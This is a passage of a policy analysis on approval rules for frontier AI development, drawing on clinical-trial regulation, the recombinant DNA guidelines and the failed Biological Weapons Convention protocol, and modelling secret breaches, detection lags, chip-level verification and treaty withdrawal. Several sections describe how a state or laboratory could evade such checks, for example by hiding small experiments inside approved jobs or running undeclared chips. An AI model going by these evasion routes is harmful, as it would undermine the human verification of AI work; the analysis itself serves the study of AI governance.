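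A fast-track pilot covering 23 member states has been running since January 2026, ahead of the law itself, according to Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act* (2026). The law is moving slowly: health ministers held only a first debate in June on the part that changes the trial rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*, and Philenews expects the first changes in 2028. The Commission justifies the reform by citing the competitiveness gap between the EU and other regions, so competition is putting pressure on the European rules whether or not they caused the gap.

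### Faster approval in China and Australia

China used to be slow to approve clinical trials, but since 2018 a company there has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. Since 2025, some innovative medicines have qualified for an answer in 30. Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy, compared approval times in Europe, the United States and China for the same industry federation, and AboutPharma's *Biotech Act* gives the results.

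| | Approval, if the authorities ask questions | Approval, if they ask none | From application to open trial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU today | 106 days | 60 days | – |
| EU under the Biotech Act | 75 days | 47 days | 294–339 days |
| United States | 96 days | 60 days | 168–276 days |
| China | 84 days | 42 days | 126–291 days |

The European and Chinese approval times look like legal limits rather than average waits. The EU regulation allows at most 60 days if regulators ask no questions and 106 if they do, and China's 42 and 84 days are its limits of 30 and 60 working days converted to calendar days. Actual waits may be quite different.

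With the reform in place, European authorities that had questions would finish in 75 days, compared with 84 for Chinese authorities. Trial sites in Europe would still take 294 to 339 days to open, as the last column shows. Most of that time goes on negotiating contracts with hospitals, settling budgets, training staff and delivering the trial medicine. The Chinese range covers only the fast track and ends at the first patient's consent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But approval can't be the main reason European trials start late, and shortening approval alone would recover only part of the lost time.

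Australia has gone furthest in removing the regulator from the decision. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee and the hospital review a trial, and the sponsor then notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the data before the trial begins. Only some high-risk products need the regulator's approval, but sponsors still have to wait for the ethics committee. Indicative timelines presented in the Council of the EU are between four and 12 weeks for Australia and the other non-EU countries listed, including seven for China, compared with 15 for the EU. The timelines were presented with a warning that the procedures are not directly comparable.

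Australia also gives small companies a tax refund worth up to 43.5 percent of what they spend on research there. When an American biotech company runs its first trial in Melbourne, it is hard to tell whether it came for the notification scheme or the refund. None of these comparisons separates the effect of approval rules from that of the supply of trained staff.

### How governments relaxed the gene-splicing rules

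Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means cutting DNA from one organism and inserting it into another. The research needed no patients, so patient numbers can't explain what happened to it. When biologists developed the technique in the early 1970s, some worried that bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumor virus might escape and infect people. Leading researchers agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety rules.

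The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for gene-splicing experiments in June 1976. They banned a few kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into classes, each with a required level of containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. A national committee, mainly university scientists, reviewed experiments that posed new risks. Any institution that took NIH money for gene-splicing work had to follow the guidelines, while companies could choose whether to follow them.

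Britain came closer to step-by-step approval. Laboratories submitted proposed experiments to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which began work in 1977 and recommended a containment level for each one. Its members included trade unionists representing laboratory workers.

Both systems loosened quickly. In December 1978, the NIH lowered containment requirements for many experiments and left more decisions to local committees. From 1980, most experiments in the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* needed only the lowest containment level. In 1982, the NIH rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary but relaxed them further. Britain adopted a scheme by the biologist Sydney Brenner that scored experiments on the chance that a bacterium would get into a human body, the chance that the inserted gene would work there, and the harm it would do. Most experiments scored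 low, and by the early 1980s they needed little more than good laboratory practice. The episode probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

### Competition or reassurance

Historians still disagree about why governments relaxed the rules on genetic engineering, even though it "may be the best documented technology ever to emerge from a laboratory," as the science historian Susan Wright writes in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016). In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Wright argues that scientific evidence cannot explain the change, because too much remained uncertain throughout the period and the evidence was compatible with several policies. She looks instead at who had power. A new biotechnology industry wanted to sell products, and elite biologists at Asilomar had treated safety as a technical matter for scientists to settle, which kept other people out of later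 decisions.

Britain and the United States faced similar pressure from industry over gene-splicing research, but British union representatives had a say in the rules, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. After 1978, worries about competitiveness overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again.

The simpler explanation, given by many biologists, is that they looked for the hazard and did not find it. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that splicing genes into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* would not make it cause epidemics. NIH scientists then inserted DNA from a mouse tumor virus into these bacteria and found them far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Laboratories later did vast numbers of experiments without any known outbreak.

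Both explanations fit the general timing, because the reassuring results and the commercial interest arrived together in the late 1970s. Either would also lead industrial countries to relax their rules at about the same time, as several did, since evidence spreads between countries at least as fast as competition does. The later safety record shows that the 1979 decision turned out well, but not which explanation is right, because the people who made the decision didn't have that record.

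The British delay supports Wright's account. Scientists in both countries could read the same results, so something other than evidence must have kept the policies apart and then brought them together. The biologists' account fits which rules were relaxed, since regulators loosened them most for the weakened *E. coli* they had tested and kept stricter controls on dangerous organisms. The American national committee remained the highest level of review for decades, especially for experiments with novel risks, until the NIH replaced it in December 2019, according to *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020). If competition alone had driven the changes, companies would have had no reason to stop pushing for looser rules after *E. coli*. Most likely, the evidence made it defensible to relax the rules, and competition affected how fast it happened, especially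 in Britain.

Neither explanation requires that laboratories actually moved abroad, because fear of losing an industry is enough to make a government act. The effect of approval is also hard to separate from the other costs of the rules, since a small university department might get permission for an experiment and still be unable to afford the sealed room it required. The NIH's power over universities came from public funding, so a biologist who left for a privately funded company was no longer legally bound by the guidelines, although many companies said they would follow them anyway.

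### Where the comparison with AI holds

If the national and international bodies in the Global Call's scheme could both demand changes to a training run, an AI laboratory might have to return to the first approver each time it satisfied the second, as drug companies had to. A joint assessment with one lead approver would avoid most of this repetition. The European experience suggests that the assessment has to be binding, since companies used the voluntary version for only 8 percent of their multinational trials.

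Drug regulators also shortened waits by treating silence as consent. A rule requiring explicit approval does not allow this, so an AI regulator that fell behind would hold up the laboratory indefinitely. To prevent such delays, the regulator would need enough staff to answer on time, or a rule that lets one approval cover more work.

The speed of reform also matters. The NIH issued its first big revision 30 months after the original guidelines, the same length as State A's lead in the running example. The EU took 18 years to move from the Directive to a working single procedure. If AI approvals turned out to be badly designed, reform at the European pace would come far too late to help the leader, and its government would know this when deciding whether to comply.

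Europe can be slow to approve trials because its regulators accept data from trials run elsewhere under equivalent principles. The European Commission found in 2012 that about 65 percent of the patient data in the main studies submitted for EU-wide approval of medicines came from outside the EU. When a trial moves to Shanghai, Europe loses investment and some patients lose early access to a treatment, but Europeans can still get the medicine eventually. A state whose rival builds a much stronger AI system first may get no share in it and may have to defend itself against it. The pressure to relax an AI rule would therefore be greater than any that drug regulators have faced. Sellers of nuclear fuel, who can give consent case by case or for a whole program, have had to weigh risks closer to these.

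A clinical trial is also easier to move than an AI laboratory. A drug company can apply in another country, but a leading AI developer depends on data centers, chips and staff that its government may not let leave. AI research would more likely shift because the rival's own laboratories gained ground. If computing power is the main constraint, as hospital capacity can be in trials, a shorter approval won't help much.

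Safety evidence may be the part of the gene-splicing precedent that transfers least to AI. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, writes that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people now hold up as a model. Part of why it worked out well is that biologists could test the feared hazard on mice, and the result still applied to the next experiment with the same weakened bacteria. An AI system that helps build its successor produces a different and more capable system, so a hundred harmless rounds of self-improvement would be some evidence about the next round, but much weaker evidence than a hundred harmless experiments with the same strain of *E. coli*. A regulator who relaxed the rule on that basis would be taking a larger risk than the NIH took when it relaxed its rules in 1978.

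## What a party gains by breaking or leaving the agreement

A state that loses ground under an approval rule can press for a lighter rule, as drug companies and biologists did. It can also defect by withdrawing openly, breaking the rule in secret or interpreting it too loosely. The other parties learn of an open withdrawal before the research speeds up, and of a secret breach some time afterward, if at all. They can see a loose interpretation as it happens, but may spend years arguing about whether it breaks the agreement.

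### The gain from a secret breach

Suppose State A stops waiting for approvals and tells nobody. Its laboratories now work at full speed instead of the pace the rule allows. Full speed is 1 by definition, so each month of cheating gives A an extra (1 − pace) months of progress. This goes on until the other parties notice. The time between a breach and its discovery is the detection lag, which gives

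gain = (1 − pace) × detection lag

In the running example, State A's pace under step-by-step approval is 0.667. If A breaks the agreement and nobody notices for six months, it gains 0.333 × 6 = 2 months of lead compared with complying. Its seven-month lead grows to 7.6 months instead of shrinking to 5.6. State B, with a pace of 0.9 under program authorization, would gain only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months from a breach of the same length. The stricter rule is therefore more tempting to break. To make A's gain as small as B's, the other parties would have to discover A's breach within 0.6/0.333 = 1.8 months, or a little under eight weeks.

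These figures are upper limits because they assume that A drops every wait at once and that secrecy doesn't slow its research. Secrecy would slow it, because staff who are hiding research have to keep false records and avoid the data centers that inspectors visit. If secrecy held a party to 0.9 of full speed, B would gain nothing by cheating, because it already runs at that speed under the agreement, but A would still gain 1.4 months.

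Faster AI agents would increase the temptation to cheat. With agents ten times faster, A's pace is only 0.17, and cheating undetected for six months would gain it five months of lead at the new speed. B's gain stays at 0.6 months if its authorization covers a period of time, but rises to 3.2 months if it covers a fixed amount of work. Authorizing a fixed amount of work therefore keeps the two states closer in pace but gives B more reason to cheat.

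### Records that would shorten the lag

Step-by-step approval can help the other parties find a breach sooner because it leaves more records to check. The hypothetical laboratory would receive 64 dated decisions in a quarter, each describing a piece of work and the computing power it needs. If inspectors also knew what had run on the laboratory's chips, they could spot a large job that had no matching decision. Under program authorization, they would have only one decision and a log that the laboratory keeps itself, so an unapproved training run would look much like an approved one unless it went over the stated limit.

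Approval files alone are not enough to detect cheating, because a state can tell its regulator to sign everything within minutes. The files would also need to show when each application arrived, when the regulator decided and when the job started, so that a review cut from five days to five minutes would be easy to spot. To prevent backdating, the laboratory could send the other parties a digital fingerprint of each application on the day it files it. This short code would no longer match if the text were changed, but it does not reveal the text, so it would give rivals nothing more to copy.

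Gan draws a similar list from nuclear arms control: declared computing facilities, training records that inspectors can audit, and agreed inspection procedures. It is unclear how well these would work for AI. A 1989 American assessment of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters strategically, and having a response ready in time. A's 1.8 months would have to cover both collecting and judging. A state that plans to cheat will start the day after the inspectors leave, so the whole interval between inspections counts toward the lag. Inspections every six weeks would leave less than two weeks to analyze the records.

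Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" that can be used to verify what the chip has done. Such checks could happen in near real time, cutting the lag from the months that inspectors need to days or hours. States would first need a design they all trusted, oversight of the factories and a registry of chips. A government could still claim that some chips had gone missing in transit and run them in a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to help look for such sites.

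Small experiments are the other weak point. They make up 60 of the laboratory's 64 decisions, and each uses so little computing power that the laboratory could hide it inside an approved job. A lag of 1.8 months therefore looks achievable for large training runs on declared chips, but doubtful for small experiments and for anything run on undeclared chips.

### Whether a state wants to break the rule

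Whether a two-month lead is worth giving up an agreement depends on how dangerous a race would be and how much a state would gain by winning it. Three game-theoretic models from 2026 represent this tradeoff. None includes approval granularity, but it could be added to each.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. A racing state improves its chances of building superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would harm both states. A pausing state puts safety first and can still win, though its chances are worse against a rival that races. The key variable is C,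 the harm from losing control, measured on a scale where the benefit of a safe win is 1.

The two states end up in one of four situations, depending on the size of the frontrunner's advantage, the value of winning, C, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The table puts numbers into the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

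| Situation | What the states do | Values of C, equal rivals | Values of C, clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

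Subversion is the situation closest to the running example. Suppose C = 2, meaning that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. If it races alone, that chance rises to 38 percent, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 even after subtracting the risk of disaster. The frontrunner knows this, but its expected payoff is still higher if it pauses (0.51) than if it races (0.45), because it will probably win anyway and a race would expose it to the full 15 percent risk. A safety agreement would collapse because the laggard would defect, even if the frontrunner complied.

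In the model, a state can only pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. Approval rules of different granularity would fall between the two. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, and expect it to be rational only under very specific circumstances. Suppose step-by-step approval gave a safety level of 0.95 and program authorization 0.90. If the frontrunner approved step by step and the laggard by program, the same formula would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 18 percent. This would be a mild form of Subversion, though both states would be complying with the agreement.

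*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop their technology at any speed from zero to full and change that speed at any moment. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as safety research and institutions make progress. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and more likely the further past it the firm gets. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

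The firms can settle into racing at full speed or into pacing, in which they move forward together exactly as fast as the safety threshold. Either is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing its behavior alone. Which one can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh put this danger into one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β), upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

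Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, firms that start tied at the threshold can't sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere is not. Between the cutoffs, both are possible.

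In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome can last. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. As in the assurance game, each firm needs confidence that the other will pace. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for profit-seeking firms but think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

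Approval granularity would enter the model through the speed g. Fudenberg and Koh use one value for both firms because both keep to the same safety threshold, but unequal approval rules would set a different permitted speed for each state. If safety research kept up with State A's pace of 0.667, the lower cutoff in their example would be 0.33. If it kept up with State B's pace of 0.9, the cutoff would be 0.1, and much less danger would sustain pacing. Under the model, an approval rule is too fine if it holds a laboratory below the speed of safety progress, because the laboratory then gives up capability without reducing the risk. A laboratory that moves faster than safety progress under a generous program authorization runs ahead of the threshold.

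### A hidden lead

The basic version of this model assumes that each firm can see how far the other has got. In an extension, a new system stays inside the company for a fixed time before the company deploys it and the rival learns of it. A firm that has promised to pace can race during that time and build up a lead of

L × (1 − g)

where L is the length of the delay. This is the breach formula again, with the permitted speed g in the place of pace and L as the detection lag. When the rival finds out, it starts racing as well, but by then it can't win back the ground it lost. The fear that a rival will answer by racing is what keeps both firms honest, and the longer the delay, the weaker that fear becomes.

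Pacing can sometimes survive even when capabilities are hidden. Below the lower cutoff, it fails at any delay. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm with a secret head start. Between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can tolerate delays up to some maximum, provided that the risk of disaster stays low enough to make racing the best response to cheating. They conclude that firms can gain by letting outsiders track their internal progress, for example by having evaluators work inside the company. A state under step-by-step approval has more to gain from each hidden month, so the longest tolerable delay would presumably be shorter.

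The advantage of moving first is also at the center of the test in Aarne and Petrie, who ask which type of agreement would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning a race. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of winning at 1.5. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. If an open race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, defecting first is worthwhile only when

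1.5 × 0.9 × (chance of winning) > 1

so the first defector needs a chance of at least 74 percent. The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a chance of 56 percent is enough.

Aarne and Petrie use the test to compare two kinds of agreement. In one, states only verify each other's compliance, and a state that catches a cheat can drop its own restrictions immediately. In the other, the chips themselves block any computation that breaks the rules. If one state secretly finds a way around these locks, its rival must still work out how to unlock its own chips after discovering the breach. They therefore think that verification would probably be more stable, although the end of a verification-only agreement could set off a very fast race because both sides would still have all their chips.

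The same reasoning applies to approvals. Chips could block any training run that lacks a signed approval, which would make step-by-step approval hard to evade. If State A got around the locks, it would keep moving ahead of the pace the rule allows until State B had detected the violation and then unlocked its own chips. If detection took six months and unlocking took three, A would gain 3 months instead of 2.

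Approval granularity would affect this test by changing a state's chance of winning, though Aarne and Petrie give no formula for converting months of lead into a probability. The result also depends on each state's starting position. If A believes that its seven-month lead gives it a 70 percent chance of winning an open race, a breach has to add only about four percentage points to reach the threshold. B, with a 30 percent chance, would have to add 44. In the running example, the state with the stricter approvals therefore also needs the smaller gain.

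### Why the response window shrinks

Detecting a breach helps only if the other state can still respond. The response window is the time a state has to answer a rival's breach before the rival's gain becomes decisive. Gan asks how long a mutual pause can last when that window gets shorter. In Gan's game, two states stop research on more capable AI for 36 months but continue their safety research, and either can secretly resume the paused research. Each state's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and gets away with it, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

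If a state cheats and is caught in time, its payoff falls to 1 because the other state restarts too. Let q be the chance of getting caught within the response window. The average payoff from cheating is then 3.2 − 2.2q, which is no better than the 2.5 from cooperation once q reaches 32 percent, so deterrence does not require near-certain detection. Achieving a 32 percent chance of detection within six months takes twice as much monitoring as achieving it within 12. Each state gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and will spend no more than that on monitoring, so cooperation can hold as long as deterrence costs less than 1.5.

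The window shrinks because the pause stops research but not data center construction. The follower stays nominally six months behind throughout the pause, but research speed doubles every year as chips accumulate, so a secret program that begins in month 24 has four times the research speed of one that begins on the first day. The window shrinks by less than a factor of four because extra chips do not speed up what the follower learns from the leader.

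| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of deterrence to each state | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breach, the cost passes 1.5 earlier, at month 14.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

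The parties can also make cooperation last longer. In one variant, the agreement requires the follower to do the same safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game makes cooperation more valuable, so it lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. The game doesn't apply after that, because the pause is due to end before a cheating follower could catch up.

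Like the other numbers in Gan's models, the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative. The game also treats the leader as beaten as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, the leader still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6, even if it waits out the whole pause while the follower cheats from the first day, so a breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A riskier race also doesn't always make the agreement easier to sustain. With the simulation's 80 percent risk for a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible for the first six months, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

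In the game, finer approvals would lower the payoff from complying, might make monitoring cheaper by leaving better records, and would change the window, because states keep advancing under an approval rule but not under a pause. If the approval burden cut the leader's payoff from complying from 2.5 to 2.3 and everything else in Gan's example stayed the same, cooperation would last until about month 14.5 instead of 18.9. If the burden exceeded roughly 0.24, a tenth of what cooperation is worth, keeping the leader compliant would take more monitoring than it would be willing to pay for. Cheaper monitoring could cancel this out. Nobody has measured either effect for AI research.

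### Defecting in the open

A state gains less lead each month by interpreting a rule loosely than by breaking it secretly, but it can keep doing so for longer. Suppose State A announces that one signature for a 90-day program satisfies a rule that the other parties understood to require approval for each step. Its pace rises from 0.667 to 0.9, so it gains 0.233 months of lead for every month the dispute lasts. After a year the gain is 2.8 months, more than it would get from six months of undetected cheating. Such disputes can last many years, as the one over whaling permits did.

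Open withdrawal gives a state no head start if the other parties are free to speed up on the same day. State A would instead leave to stop losing ground to B, since the gap between them stays the same if both develop at full speed. B has an interest in keeping the agreement, because it gains on A for as long as the agreement lasts.

Most treaties that allow withdrawal require notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes four months for an agreement that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model. The period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outside state that had been far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and begun building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, though the fastest planned at gigawatt scale will take 12.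 Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements compared in an earlier study. The right period would change if construction got faster or if members could reliably anticipate new data centers.

Notice protects the states that stay, because they can start responding before the research speeds up. But it also shortens the lead of the state that leaves. Four months of notice would shorten A's lead by a further 0.9 months, and 12 months of notice would shorten it by 2.8. A long notice period therefore makes secret cheating more attractive relative to leaving openly. Finke makes a related point about sovereignty, that a state with too little room to leave an agreement becomes more likely to violate it.

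The notice period is also a tempting time to cheat. Finke assumes that members cannot technically halt each other's AI development, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that is about to leave may care less about its reputation with the other members. If A dropped its approvals on the day it gave notice and nobody found out, it would gain 1.3 months by the time its obligations ended. Inspections should therefore continue through the notice period, and probably become more frequent.

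Some treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also require a departing state to explain which extraordinary events forced it to leave. A state can then leave with its reputation intact if the others accept its explanation, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. The drafters of an approval rule would have to decide whether losing a lead to a rival that approves by program counts as an extraordinary event. If it counts, State A could leave whenever its lead shrank, even if every party had kept the rule. If it does not count, a state that wanted to leave for this reason would have to invent another reason or cheat.

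## Who joins when the same rule costs parties different amounts

A state deciding whether to sign an agreement makes much the same calculation as one deciding whether to leave, but it has not yet seen how the other parties behave or how long its own approvals take. It will join if it expects to be better off inside the agreement than outside, a requirement called the participation condition.

### What joining has to be worth

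For an approval rule, the condition is roughly

r × H > b + v × m

Here r is how much the state's own signature lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and H is the harm a catastrophe would do to that state. On the other side, b is the part of the approval burden that consists of lost money or secrets rather than lost time, m is the number of months of lead the state loses by joining, and v is the value it places on a month of lead. Although all states share the risk, each counts only the reduction that depends on its own signature.

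State A still approves step by step and is seven months ahead of State B, which approves by program. State C is 24 months behind A and would approve step by step if it joined. In the table, which covers the first year, every state loses 100 points in a catastrophe. The figures are invented, except for the months, which are calculated from the paces.

| | Leader (A) | Close follower (B) | Distant follower (C) |
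|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk from its signature | 10 percentage points, worth 10 | 10 percentage points, worth 10 | 0.5 percentage points, worth 0.5 |
| Burden apart from lost time | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground lost by joining | 2.8 months | Gains 2.8 months | 4 months |
| Value of one month | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Net result of joining | +2.4 | +14.6 | −1.5 |

A joins by a narrow margin. It would refuse if it valued a month of lead at more than about 2.9 points, or if the agreement cut the risk by less than 7.6 percentage points. B gains so much from the difference in approvals that it would sign even if the rule made nobody safer. B's eagerness to sign is therefore poor evidence that it fears a catastrophe, and A's negotiators would know this. If B got most of its speed from copying A, it would gain only two or three months in total, instead of 2.8 months every year.

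C stays out because A and B will restrain themselves with or without it, so it gets most of the extra safety without joining. A and B can tolerate this for a while, since C would need 72 months at full speed to catch up with A. To bring C in, they could offer it something worth more than 1.5 points a year. The Beijing signatories' idea of opening global markets only to countries that pass an audit would do this. C might also sign without giving anything up, if its laboratories do no work that the rule covers. The rule would begin to constrain C only when its laboratories got close to the frontier, and by then C would face the same calculation as A or B.

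States may also disagree about r. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American developers. Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too, he said, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). If followers generally think this way, they will put off an agreement until they have nearly caught up, when the leader has the least lead to give up.

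*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, suggests instead that the Chinese Communist Party probably believes it has its own laboratories under control and sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. In that case China would value an agreement highly, but mostly for its limits on the United States.

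### How one text can weigh unequally

A and B bear different burdens because they apply the rule differently. Two laboratories can also bear very different burdens under the same wording, because a more automated laboratory finishes each step sooner and so needs approval more often.

Laboratory X relies on AI agents and completes a research step in two working days. Laboratory Y relies mainly on people and needs ten days for a step that makes the same progress. Both must wait one day for approval before each step. A month has 20 working days.

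| | Laboratory X | Laboratory Y |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per month with no rule | 10 | 2 |
| Approvals and steps per month under the rule | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Pace | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Steps lost per month | 3.3 | 0.2 |

X gives up a third of its speed and Y gives up a tenth, so X goes from doing five times as much research as Y to doing less than four times as much.

The choice of approver also affects pace. If X's government requires an outside regulator that takes two days, while Y's allows an in-house reviewer who answers in half a day, X's pace falls to 0.5 and Y's rises to 0.95. Both governments could truthfully say that a human explicitly approved every step.

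Disclosure makes the rule's burden more unequal. With a one-day wait, X files 6.7 applications a month. If one application in 20 leaks and each leak saves the rival a whole step, Y gains a third of a step a month, or 18 percent more research. Y's applications leak at the same rate but give X only about 1 percent more. The laboratory with more ideas in its applications therefore loses more from leaks, even if each application is equally likely to leak.

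Some of this inequality is deliberate. A laboratory whose agents do nearly all the work is closer to the loop that worries the Beijing signatories, and a rule that slowed X and Y equally would put X under too little scrutiny. But a good safety reason for a burden doesn't make it lighter, and the state that bears it will still count it when deciding whether to join.

According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration set up a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models in 2026. American companies had to hold back releases, and export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. But the system exempted Chinese open-weight models, partly because American technology companies had objected to restrictions on them. These controls apply to releases, not research, so they slow a laboratory's next model only indirectly.

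Beijing sees the opposite imbalance. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post demanding that the United States first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies, and asking for third-party audits of firms such as Anthropic. The think tank replies that much of this is already happening, since US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

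Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. He may well be right about program authorization. If X waited one day before each 20-day program, it would lose about 0.6 months a year, far less than the uncertainty about how long the American lead is. Under the step-by-step rule, it would lose four months a year, and his argument would no longer hold.

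### The inspection protocol the United States rejected

The United States has already turned down one agreement, a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of what it would have had to disclose. The 1972 convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add them in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. States would declare their biodefence programs, their high-containment laboratories and certain vaccine and fermentation plants. An international body would send small teams to randomly chosen declared sites and could investigate suspected breaches.

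In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that more drafting would not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify, would do little to deter a country that wanted germ weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In terms of the participation condition, Washington thought r was close to zero and b was high.

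Every party would have signed the same text, but the United States had the largest biotechnology industry and a very large biodefence program, so it had a great deal to declare and protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported on secret American projects, including one in which the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep this work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. They said the projects were defensive and legal.

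The protocol's supporters answered objections about secrecy by pointing out that the host government could limit what visitors saw, and that drug companies already routinely let in regulators' inspectors. The United States had also accepted foreign inspectors in its chemical plants when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Supporters answered objections about verification by saying that the protocol aimed to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that nobody had promised certain detection. Some added that American negotiators had pushed for narrower declarations and fewer visits, then complained that the text was weak.

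The comparison with chemical weapons is a good reply to concerns about business secrets but a weaker one to concerns about verification. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, which leave traces in a plant's accounts, while a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial and quickly destroy the evidence. An inspector therefore learns less from a visit to a vaccine plant than from one to a chemical plant.

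It is hard to tell how much the burden mattered, because Washington also thought the benefit was small. Comparing the United States with Europe gives a partial answer. Britain and Germany had big drug industries, and European companies had also objected to routine visits, yet the European Union wanted to finish the negotiations using Tóth's text. Business secrets alone therefore don't explain the American refusal. The size and secrecy of American biodefence work, and the administration's low opinion of what inspections could find, probably mattered more. The other states did not go ahead without the United States, so its refusal ended the agreement for everyone, as A's would in the example.

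Secrecy could be a greater obstacle for an AI rule than for vaccine plant inspections. Touring a vaccine plant reveals too little to copy its process, but an application to run an AI experiment may describe the whole idea in two pages. Showing inspectors only digital fingerprints of the applications would reduce the risk of leaks.

### What Washington and Beijing say about falling behind

President Trump has come closer to accepting safeguards, provided the United States keeps its lead. In a November 2026 interview with CBS News, he said he didn't "mind guardrails" but opposed regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Two months earlier, he had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. After his visit to China, he told NBC that he and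 Xi had agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which cites Reuters.

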